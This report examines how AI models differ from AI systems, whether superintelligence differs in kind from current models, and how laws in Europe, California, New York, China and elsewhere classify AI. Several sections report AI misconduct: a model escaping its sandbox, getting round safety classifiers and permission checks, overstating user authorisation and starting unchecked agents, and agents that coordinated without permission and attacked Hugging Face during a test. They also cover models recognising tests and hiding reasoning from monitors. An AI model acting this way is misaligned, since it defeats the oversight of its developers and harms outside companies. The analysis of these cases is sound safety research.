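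The proposal is weakest in how it treats filters. The paper's table counts some filters with trained parameters as part of the model, but its discussion of European law treats output filters as parts of the system. This inconsistency matters because the classifiers that guard today's chatbots are typically trained networks. If they belonged to the model, adjusting a classifier would change the model even if the chatbot's own weights stayed the same.

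Another rule in the same paper can resolve this problem. Trained parts belong to one model if they work together to produce a single result and cannot produce it separately. A classifier can label a text as dangerous without the chatbot's weights, so it is best treated as a second model inside the same system. An adapter is part of the same model as the weights it modifies, because it is useless without them.

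Even with this repair, the line doesn't separate safe arrangements from unsafe ones. The Context's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic limited how well Fable 5 helped build advanced language models, without telling the user when it did so. The methods it lists are changing the prompt, adding steering vectors (which shift the network's internal activity while it runs) and using adapters or similar small retrained parts. All of these could have the same effect on an answer, so someone who saw only the answers could not tell which method Anthropic had used. Yet under the definition, a changed prompt belongs to the system and an adapter belongs to the model, while steering vectors don't clearly belong to either.

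The proposal is therefore more useful for settling who controls a part than for locating a danger. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* accepts much of this. It uses the boundary to make sure somebody is responsible for every obligation, and says regulators should revise or abandon the definition if it stops matching real differences in control.

### One model with two levels of safeguards

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 to the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 to vetted organisations. Anthropic's system card describes them as two configurations with "identical model weights". Fable 5.1 had additional safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Users could have it look for software flaws, for example, but not write attacks that exploit them. Mythos 5.1 relaxed some of these safeguards for people whose work needed it.

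The safeguards affect scores on ordinary tests too. In Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Fable 5.1 scores 55.8 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, and Mythos 5.1 scores 60.9 per cent. The two have the same weights, so the gap of about five percentage points probably comes mostly from the safeguards. In most of the company's tests, when the safeguards were triggered, an older model took over, Claude Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity tasks and Claude Opus 5 for biology. Part of Fable 5.1's published score may therefore come from another model's answers.

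Anthropic had used the same arrangement for Fable 5 in June. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), risky requests went to Opus 4.8, which lacked the reasoning ability to complete them. The routing is part of the product, but it works only because Opus 4.8 is a weaker model. If Anthropic replaced Opus 4.8 with a stronger model and left the routing unchanged, users would get more dangerous help.

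This case also bears on the dispute about context. In a 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that a model guaranteed never to help a bioterrorist would have to refuse all bioengineering requests, which they took to show the limits of building safety into the model. Anthropic later accepted a restriction close to that one, since Fable 5.1 hands life-science research questions to the Opus models. Blanket restrictions have turned out to be more acceptable than the essay implied. But Anthropic's access programme for scientists relaxes the restriction by checking who is asking, which supplies the missing context and is consistent with the essay's argument.

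To learn what someone could do with a stolen or jailbroken model, an assessor must test the shared model with as few safeguards as possible. Anthropic does roughly this when it tests Mythos 5.1 without safeguards to measure dangerous abilities. In some of the biology tests, the model refused too often for the results to be informative, so the company used an earlier "helpful-only" version with its refusal training removed. That version's weights differ from the finished model's, so its scores are estimates of what the finished model could do if someone overcame its refusals.

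To find out what an ordinary customer will get, an assessor must examine Fable 5.1 as sold, including the models that take over from it. The app also matters, because claude.ai's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests in Anthropic's tests. A safety rating for "Claude 5.1" would mean little unless the assessor specified the configuration.

### One model with two scores

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, also depend on the software around the model. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reports two scores from the day of Astra's release. Each was obtained with a different harness, the software that presents the task and carries out the model's moves. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's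 own features for managing context, the material available to the model at each step.

Neither figure describes the weights alone. If S(m) stands for all the systems that people could build on a model m, the model's ability can be defined as

ability(m) = the highest score of any system in S(m)

Each test tries the model in only one of these systems, so its score is a lower bound on what the model can do. The standard harness is still better for comparing companies because it keeps the software the same for every model, and the foundation treats 62.7 per cent as the like-for-like figure. But 99.9 per cent is the better starting point for judging what Astra can do. Crediting the higher score to the harness alone would be misleading, since a much weaker model would presumably do worse in the same harness.

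ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure anything dangerous, but a test of hacking could show a similar gap. If a company set a capability threshold at 80 per cent on such a test, the same weights would fall below it with one harness and above it with the other. Assessors of a product should test it with the harness its users have, while assessors of the model should use the best harness available and repeat the test when a better one appears, even if the weights haven't changed.

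### Harm before there is a product

All these cases involve something that a company has sold or published. In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Korzekwa (2023) criticises policies that concentrate on release. Under such a policy, a company develops and evaluates a system, then either releases it or sends it back for more work. This makes sense for cars, because a faulty brake line doesn't endanger the public until the car is on the road.

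Korzekwa thinks the approach fails for advanced AI, partly because tests of a finished system are a poor guide to its later behaviour. In one of his examples, the researcher Charles Ofria was simulating evolution and wanted to stop digital organisms from copying themselves faster, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment and removed the fast ones. The organisms evolved to recognise the test inputs and stopped copying themselves there, but kept copying elsewhere.

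He also argues that an advanced AI could do harm while its developers are still building or testing it, for instance by exploiting a flaw in their computers or manipulating an employee. In early 2023 he had to support this mainly with simulations, games and ordinary computer viruses. The evidence is stronger now, since OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. Anthropic's system card describes a smaller case, in which an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 use a flaw in its sandbox to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

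A model deployed internally is the hardest to classify if the only categories are models and products. It has no customers, and the company may learn little about it from testing the public version. But staff are still using a system, because they have connected the weights to instructions, tools and often the company's own code. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it started other agents with their permission checks turned off. These actions were aimed at finishing the user's task, and Anthropic found no sign that the model was pursuing a goal of its own.

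Such cases made up less than 0.01 per cent of the outputs Anthropic monitored. If a company's staff generated a hypothetical ten million outputs in a week, there could still be almost 1,000 cases at that rate. The monitoring may also have missed some. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 is among the best models it has tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection, and regards this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

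An assessor of internal deployment must therefore examine both the model's tendency to get around restrictions and the internal system, above all what the system can reach and who would notice if it misbehaved. Anthropic's description of the risk includes both levels. People's heavy reliance on the AI and its extensive access to sensitive assets are facts about the system, while its ability to act on its own and conceal what it does depends largely on the model. In the same system card, the company raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

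Korzekwa's objection is compatible with most of what Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a year later. They mainly discuss misuse, which requires someone who intends harm, and they say their argument applies less strongly to other failures. An agent can turn off a permission check to finish an engineer's task without anyone intending harm. It also has much of the context that a model writing a phishing email lacks, because the check is part of its task. Training the model to respect such checks is therefore more promising than training it to recognise phishing, but the company should still limit what the agent can access in case the training fails.

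## Whether superintelligence differs in kind from today's frontier models

Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 occasionally works around permission checks, but this finding covers only one model at one company. Some people read such findings as early signs of how a superintelligence would behave. Others think that a superintelligence, if anyone ever built one, would be so unlike the model behind a chatbot that the findings would hardly matter. They often disagree because they have different ideas of what a superintelligence would be.

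### A later stage, a set of services, or already here

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI regard chatbots and superintelligence as stages of a single project. In the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer "No" when asked whether they are suggesting that ChatGPT could kill everyone; their worry is about later systems. They call chatbots "a pit stop" for companies that are trying to build superintelligence, citing what the companies' leaders say and how much they spend. Microsoft, Amazon and Google, for example, announced plans to spend $75 to $100 billion on AI data centres in 2025.

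This is good evidence of what the companies want. But a company can aim at superintelligence and fail, or discover that it needs methods very different from those behind ChatGPT. Soares and Yudkowsky don't claim that progress will be smooth. They see no principled barrier to a breakthrough tomorrow, but accept that it might take a decade.

K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that superintelligence may never come as a single agent. Developers can automate the tasks of AI research one by one, as they do with other work, and AI can then speed up AI development without any system improving itself. The result would be a growing collection of services, each with a limited job, that together could do whatever people expect of a superintelligence. For a bridge design, one service might propose plans, another test them and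 a third look for faults, while engineers made the decisions. No service would have any use for more power once its job was done.

If Drexler is right, the argument for catastrophe is much weaker, because it is about a system that pursues a goal over a long time. Misuse and accidents would still be risks. His report shows that very high capability doesn't require agents, but companies may build them anyway. Someone who has to pass results between ten services by hand will probably pay for an agent to do it, and companies now sell such agents.

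A 2026 essay from the American research organisation RAND argues that a distributed superintelligence already exists. It points to the millions of models, agents and applications in use, and to the fact that machines run faster than people, remember more and cost little to copy. The essay argues that ordinary intelligence with these advantages adds up to collective capabilities that no single model has.

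By Bostrom's definition, the collection is a superintelligence only if it greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains, and speed and numbers alone don't establish that. The world's scientists also know far more together than any one of them does. The collection has no common goal and no owner who could switch it off, so "loss of control" would mean something different here. The essay is more convincing about remedies. Rules for a handful of leading laboratories won't reach models whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the collection counts as a superintelligence.

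### Smooth growth and safety findings

Asking whether superintelligence would differ in kind can mean asking whether development will proceed from today's models to superintelligence in small steps, or whether what researchers learn about the safety of today's models will hold for later systems. Development could proceed in small steps and still produce systems for which those safety findings no longer hold.

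Many AI safeguards depend on how a system's ability compares with that of the people and programs supervising it. As the system overtakes them, a small gain in ability can be enough to make a safeguard fail. A stair gate, similarly, works only while a child is too small or too clumsy to open it. She grows a little every week until one day she can open it, and the years in which the gate worked were no evidence about that day.

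The AI services Drexler describes would look very different from a chatbot, but if each had a limited job, tests like today's might work well for each of them.

Findings about what causes a model's behavior seem the most likely to carry over to superintelligence. Training on users' approval made GPT-4o flatter people, and there is no obvious reason the same reward wouldn't do this to a more capable model, though the flattery might be harder to notice. Reassuring test results are less likely to carry over. If a model passed a test only because it was too weak to cheat, the result no longer applies once the model is strong enough. The argument that people must get superintelligence right on the first critical try relies on this difference between weaker and stronger models, and it doesn't require a sudden jump in ability.

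### What the measures of progress can show

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has the best-known measure of whether progress is continuous. It gives models tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people need for each one. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, measured in that human time, at which METR estimates the model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but about every 89 days since 2024. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

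In May, METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, because it considers measurements above that unreliable with its current tasks. Up to that limit, horizons have grown fairly steadily, and faster in recent years. The measure can't show whether the most capable models of late 2026 are on the same curve or above it. Horizons also don't measure what a model is inclined to do, and a system that fails half of its 12-hour tasks is far from one that nobody could supervise.

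OpenAI's perplexity measure, which Jakub Pachocki proposed as an alternative to compute, doesn't depend on a list of tasks. Pachocki published the company's own figures on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), as logarithms of perplexity, so lower is better. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. After more than a year of attempts at open problems, OpenAI's models began to answer long-standing mathematical questions one after another when the company upgraded to a model at about 0.76.

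With natural logarithms, as is usual, these values correspond to perplexities of

e^0.99 ≈ 2.69 and e^0.76 ≈ 2.14

GPT-3.5 was on average about as uncertain of the next token as someone choosing among 2.7 equally likely options, compared with 2.1 for the later model. This modest-looking improvement separated a model that could hold a fluent conversation from one that produced new mathematics. Some of the abruptness may come from how people count successes, since a proof with one gap counts as no proof. But OpenAI hadn't known in advance which abilities would appear at which level. It expects more of them between 0.70 and 0.68, doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them. In a reply quoted by thezvi (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear where.

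Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR and found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The figures cover 13 models and come from a test set drawn from OpenAI's own code. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI concedes that the test set is small. If the change is real, development is still continuous in that each model is a step from the last, but the steps have become much larger.

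### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

The most common reason for expecting superintelligence to differ in kind from today's models is an intelligence explosion. In August 2026 Anthropic publicly reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, though less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version of the report was worded less confidently. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its indicators.

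METR then spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The estimate rests mainly on an index that combines many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that progress on this index was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

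The finding of no doubling has therefore not held up well, but the estimate that replaced it is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR also warns that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Either could make the acceleration look larger than it is. In polls on Anthropic's chat system, employees estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, and they concern individual employees' speed, not the whole company's.

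Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying that details of what drives the speedup could give others a roadmap, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That worry is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

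Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires the speed of progress to keep rising, so even a true doubling wouldn't be one if Anthropic then stayed at twice its former speed. METR found that Anthropic's staff still use AI mainly as an assistant, though it saw signs that work done entirely by AI would soon matter more. It saw no sign of a major obstacle to further progress in the following year, but wasn't confident about this.

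The finding's effect on people's views depends partly on what they expected. thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, sees it as confirmation that AI may soon improve itself without people. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, treats Anthropic's warnings as part of its pitch to investors. The post also reports chief executive Dario Amodei's view on 30 November that AI could not yet build its own successor but might soon be able to. The post may be right about Anthropic's motives, but they don't bear on METR's estimate, since METR took no payment from Anthropic for the work.

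### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, someone attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that the attackers were probably its own AI agents, whose cybersecurity abilities it had been testing.

METR published a short independent investigation on 26 August. OpenAI had meant to isolate the roughly 1,200 agents in the evaluation from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

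Training rewards models for scoring well, so it is not very surprising that the agents would look for information about the scoring. The attack fits a modest version of instrumental convergence, because the agents gained access to a real company's systems as a step towards something else. But it is not evidence that they wanted power or survival for its own sake. They were also taking a cybersecurity test, which involves breaking into things, so an agent booking a hotel would have much less reason to attempt a similar attack.

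The incident is stronger evidence about supervision. OpenAI didn't recognise the agents' part in the attack until a week after it ended, and testing one agent alone could not have revealed how hundreds would act together. This partly supports RAND's concern about groups of agents, although these agents worked for one company in one evaluation and were not spread across the world.

OpenAI contained the agents once it understood what had happened, and later paused some training while it improved its safeguards. So the attack was a serious failure of containment but not a loss of control. It was also the kind of warning that people who expect gradual progress hope to get.

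### When a model knows it is being tested

When models can recognise tests, a reassuring result becomes less informative, and by how much depends on how often they do. As an invented example, suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has harmful goals, and her tests would catch nine in ten such models. If a harmless model always passes, a pass lowers the chance to

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%

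Now suppose that a harmful model would recognise the tests 95 per cent of the time and behave well whenever it did. The tests would then catch only 4.5 per cent of harmful models (0.05 × 0.9), and after a pass the chance would be

(0.1 × 0.955) / (0.1 × 0.955 + 0.9) ≈ 9.6%

The model has passed the same tests in both cases, but in the second the assessor has learned almost nothing.

Real test results have the same difficulty, though nobody knows the right numbers. Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behaviour have given its larger models better (lower) scores, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. The larger models may be better behaved, or they may be better at recognising tests. Fable 5.2 is one of the two Claude models that most often say they suspect they are being tested, and Jared Kaplan,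 Anthropic's chief science officer, warns that growing awareness of tests complicates the trend.

Developers also read a model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before an answer. This works only if the model does its important reasoning there. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a LessWrong post, draganover (2026) collects evidence that models with better perplexity can do more work without writing it down. The evidence is a correlation across models, but the link is plausible because a better predictor may not need to write out steps that a weaker one does. Kaplan accepts that more capable pretrained models can do more reasoning internally, and adds that Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what appears in its chain of thought when asked.

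A monitor that reads chains of thought may become less useful as models improve, even without deliberate concealment. Of the evidence from 2026, this is probably the closest to showing that a safeguard can stop working because models have become more capable. Kaplan still expects independent monitoring models to catch particular kinds of misconduct, such as escaping a sandbox, if developers strengthen the monitors along with the models they watch.

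### The November statements and the replies to them

On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on X that superintelligence "is arriving". The day before, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he said he had found with Claude. Wang argued that a lack of intelligence no longer kept AI from greatly surpassing people in every field, and that what remained was "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" (quoted in Raj, 2026, *Superintelligence is arriving*). He didn't think people could keep control of a superintelligence a thousand times as capable as they are, and he urged the industry not to treat such a system as inevitable.

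Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, notes that nobody had checked the proof when Wang wrote. Even a correct proof would be a success in a field where ideas are easy to try and proofs can be checked without a laboratory, and it wouldn't show how well a model does in medicine or in running a factory. The gaps Wang lists are also substantial. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same things, unwritten know-how and experiments that take months, to slow AI down. Wang and the sceptics could agree on what is missing and still disagree on whether supplying it will take two years or forty.

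Elon Musk went further than Wang, declaring the same day that superintelligence "has arrived", according to Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’ as Meta AI chief warns*. Common Dreams, an American news site, collected replies to Wang. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein said that no superintelligence was coming and that the danger lay in the people who control the software. The statistician Will Fithian largely agreed with Wang but pointed out that Wang had not offered to slow Meta down. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes a second post in which Wang defended Meta's record, including its months-long delay of its Muse model.

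OpenAI's own statement that month was more specific, proposing limits on how intelligent superintelligence may become relative to people. These limits could rise as safety techniques and people's own abilities improve. OpenAI argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. It also proposed requiring developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Perplexity and other evaluations would help define the thresholds, and the condition for passing the first one would concern how well people can monitor the models.

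OpenAI's thresholds lie along one scale, so it in effect treats development as continuous. Each threshold calls for new evidence, so OpenAI also assumes that safety findings don't automatically carry over. This position is coherent, but the scale has no obvious mark for human ability, so it's unclear how anyone would use it to limit a system relative to people. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki set no first limit and no date. It also reports an objection from Microsoft's AI chief that different laboratories' scores aren't directly comparable.

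Pachocki himself had listed several weaknesses. One, as Mint's *Explained* summarises, is that text contains some unpredictability that no model can remove, and nobody knows how much. Near that limit, a tiny improvement in perplexity could accompany a large gain in ability, in which case equal steps on the scale would not be equally safe.

Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's own figures and welcomed the exchange, but argued that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, which can greatly improve a model after pretraining. His comparison of four OpenAI models, as IT之家 reports it, shows how much this matters. The capability score comes from the same type of index that METR used.

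| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was clearly more capable. Such a limit would also give developers a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, and Kaplan warns that badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase scores. He would combine several measures, including benchmarks of finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and outside auditors working inside the companies.

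Neither company's proposal settles what should happen if the safeguards work. Many people in this debate, including Wang, reject a "handover" of society to AI. In *AI #197*, thezvi replies that this is not a plan, because there would be strong pressure to let an aligned superintelligence make more and more decisions. This objection applies even if the system has good goals, so no safety test of a present model could resolve it.

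### Which properties have appeared

The table gives the position in early December 2026 for properties that people once discussed mostly as hypothetical.

| Property | Observed? | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising a test | Yes | How often it changes behaviour is uncertain |
| Breaking out of a test into a real company's systems | Yes | During a test of hacking ability |
| Coordinating with other agents without permission | Yes | Among agents in one company's evaluation |
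| Seeking access as a means to another end | Yes | Apparently to understand the scoring |
| Speeding up AI research | Probably | About twofold at one company, with wide uncertainty |
| Building a successor without people | No | Amodei thinks it may be possible soon |
| Pursuing a lasting goal of its own against its developers | No clear case | A model that hid such a goal well could also look like this |
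| Escaping human control for good | No | OpenAI contained its agents |
| Greatly exceeding the best people in virtually every domain | No | Musk disagrees; Wang calls it close |

Some of these properties have appeared without the others. GPT-6 Astra can find unknown flaws in a browser, and OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack, though none of these systems is better than people at everything. An assessor can therefore look for each property in existing models, whatever she thinks of the word "superintelligence". The properties marked "yes" don't show that the rest must follow, because several of the remaining ones depend on goals that ordinary training may or may not produce.

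Companies and the public could also discover these properties at different times. In October, Anthropic had not released its most capable models, and METR could assess them only because the company gave it access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. It also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI research, almost four months before METR published the review.

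## How laws and company policies divide the three

Anthropic set its own early-warning threshold for AI research and can change it. Legislators have defined their own categories, mostly for products and foundation models. Hardly any legal text defines superintelligence, and the US executive branch now uses a nearly identical term for all AI systems.

### Europe's two sets of rules

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems mainly by what people use them for. It bans a few uses, such as exploiting someone's age or disability to distort their behaviour in harmful ways. It sets strict requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as sorting job applications or scoring credit. An ordinary chatbot isn't high-risk, but its provider must make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, and the bans on harmful manipulation still apply. The Act has no category for companion chatbots.

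A separate chapter covers general-purpose AI models, regardless of how they are used. A model qualifies if it "displays significant generality", can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many other products. Its provider must document it, give information to the firms that build on it and publish a summary of the training data.

The EU AI Act places further duties on providers of models "with systemic risk". They must test these models, including by attacking them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can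 add a model that used less compute.

The Act has no category for AGI or superintelligence. Its preamble mentions models that copy themselves and problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent", but lists them among the risks of general-purpose models. A superintelligence sold in Europe would be in the same legal class as a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations. The Commission could restrict or withdraw it, but no level of ability would trigger this automatically.

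A voluntary code of practice adds some detail, including on loss of control and on help with biological and chemical weapons. Bello (2026), in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, points out that companies following the code are expected to set risk tiers based on capabilities, but each company can define its own.

### One death or fifty in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two AI laws within about two weeks in the autumn of 2025. Senate Bill 243 concerns companion chatbots, and Senate Bill 53 frontier models. The table compares the two laws as signed.

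| | SB 243 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| **What it covers** | AI systems with human-like responses that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship | Foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
| **Who has duties** | Whoever offers the chatbot to users in California | The model's developer, above all one with yearly revenue over $500 million |
| **Harm it targets** | Suicide, self-harm and sexual content for minors | A single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage |
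| **Main duties** | A protocol for crises, with referrals to help; reminders for minors every three hours to take a break; yearly reports from July 2027 | A published safety framework; a report on each new model; notice of critical incidents within 15 days |
| **Enforcement** | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation | The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation |

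SB 243 covers chatbots based on what they can do, not what their designers intended, so it seems to cover ChatGPT as well as Replika. It exempts customer-service bots, as well as video game characters that can't discuss mental health or anything else outside the game. A New York law on AI companions from the same year covers only systems "designed to simulate" a lasting relationship, so OpenAI could more easily argue that it doesn't apply to ChatGPT.

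SB 243 places its duties on whoever offers the chatbot. Anthropic dealt with its model's weakness in conversations about suicide mainly in its own app. A firm that built a counselling app on the same model would need its own protocol, and SB 243 would not require Anthropic to fix the model for that firm's users.

SB 53 covers damage on a very different scale, and only when a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. Like the EU, California therefore treats loss of control as a risk of foundation models and doesn't need to define superintelligence.

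Neither SB 243 nor SB 53 fully addresses harm that one model contributes to across many separate conversations. Suppose that a flaw in a popular model contributed to sixty suicides in sixty conversations. The total would exceed SB 53's threshold of fifty deaths, but the law counts only deaths from a single incident, and these would not fit any of the three kinds of incident it covers. Under SB 243, each family might be able to sue the company that ran the app, but nobody would have to add up the cases. A comparison of SB 53 with the AI Act by Gomez and colleagues (2026) also found no mechanism for combining related incidents that each fall below the threshold.

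### Newsom's veto and New York's version

In September 2024 Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill covering models whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. It would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down completely, and would have barred them from releasing it if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties.

In his veto message, Newsom warned that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than large ones, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to basic functions whenever a large model performed them, regardless of whether the system was used in a high-risk setting.

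The viruses designed with the fairly small Evo models support Newsom's first objection. His second objection supports regulating by use, as Europe does for AI systems. That approach works better for a hospital's diagnostic tool than for misuse, because someone who wants help with a weapon won't ask for it in a setting that a regulator has classified as high-risk.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same compute limit but doesn't forbid release. Developers that cross the limit have to publish and report instead. This presumably made the limit easier to accept, since a badly placed limit does less damage if it mainly leads to unnecessary reports.

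Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it. As amended, it is similar to California's SB 53, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. It takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered some distilled models, if the distillation cost more than $5 million, which would have partly closed the gap that distillation leaves in compute limits.

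### Companion rules in Washington and Beijing

The US Federal Trade Commission began its inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025 by sending orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and the developer of Character.AI. It asked how they test for harm to children and how they make money from users' engagement. The list includes makers of both dedicated companions and general chatbots, so the agency, like California, considered how people use a product as well as how the company describes it. The inquiry collects information and imposes no new safety standard.

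China has gone further with its rules on human-like interactive services, which took effect on 15 July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 covered services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally. It required a reminder after two hours of continuous use, a human to take over when a user threatened suicide, and a security assessment once a service had a million registered users. The South China Morning Post reported in July 2026 that ByteDance and Alibaba were removing humanlike custom agents (*ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*). They could do this without changing a model because the rules apply to products.

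### A bill that defines artificial superintelligence

US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It is one of very few legislative texts that define "artificial superintelligence". The definition covers AI that can work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, match or exceed human performance in most domains, and potentially modify itself in ways that could circumvent human control. It also covers AI that someone could easily modify to have all of these characteristics.

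The bill's definition sets a lower bar than Bostrom's, because a system that only matches people in most domains could meet it. By most definitions, that system would be AGI. But the bill also includes autonomy and self-modification, which many definitions of AGI leave out but which matter most to the argument for catastrophe. Read strictly, the bill's definition would exclude a system that outperformed every scientist but only answered questions.

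The bill's main duties depend on training compute, which can be measured, rather than on this definition. Developers of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to submit it to an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy before deployment, with fines of at least $1 million a day for violations. The programme would look for signs of loss of control and of superintelligence, which nobody can measure well, and help Congress decide on permanent oversight. The bill apparently hasn't moved beyond committee.

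### Twenty jurisdictions, 52 definitions

Most countries have no frontier AI company, so their governments can only regulate models built elsewhere. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines how the EU and nineteen countries do this. The researchers searched for laws, guidance, strategies and bills up to 30 July 2026 and found 101 relevant documents.

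Only 42 of these documents define general-purpose AI or a type of it. They contain 52 definitions: 27 of "generative AI", 13 of "large language model", 8 of "general-purpose AI" and 6 of "foundation model", with some overlap. Many therefore describe what a model produces, such as text or images, rather than how many different things it can do. Such a definition covers a small program that only draws cartoons but may exclude a very capable model that generates no content.

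Definitions are also rarest in binding documents, where they would matter most. Fifteen of the twenty binding documents impose obligations without defining the class of AI they apply to. Half of the definitions describe a model, while only four clearly describe a system in the EU's sense. It is therefore unclear in many jurisdictions whether a rule applies to the company that trains a model or the one that builds an app on it.

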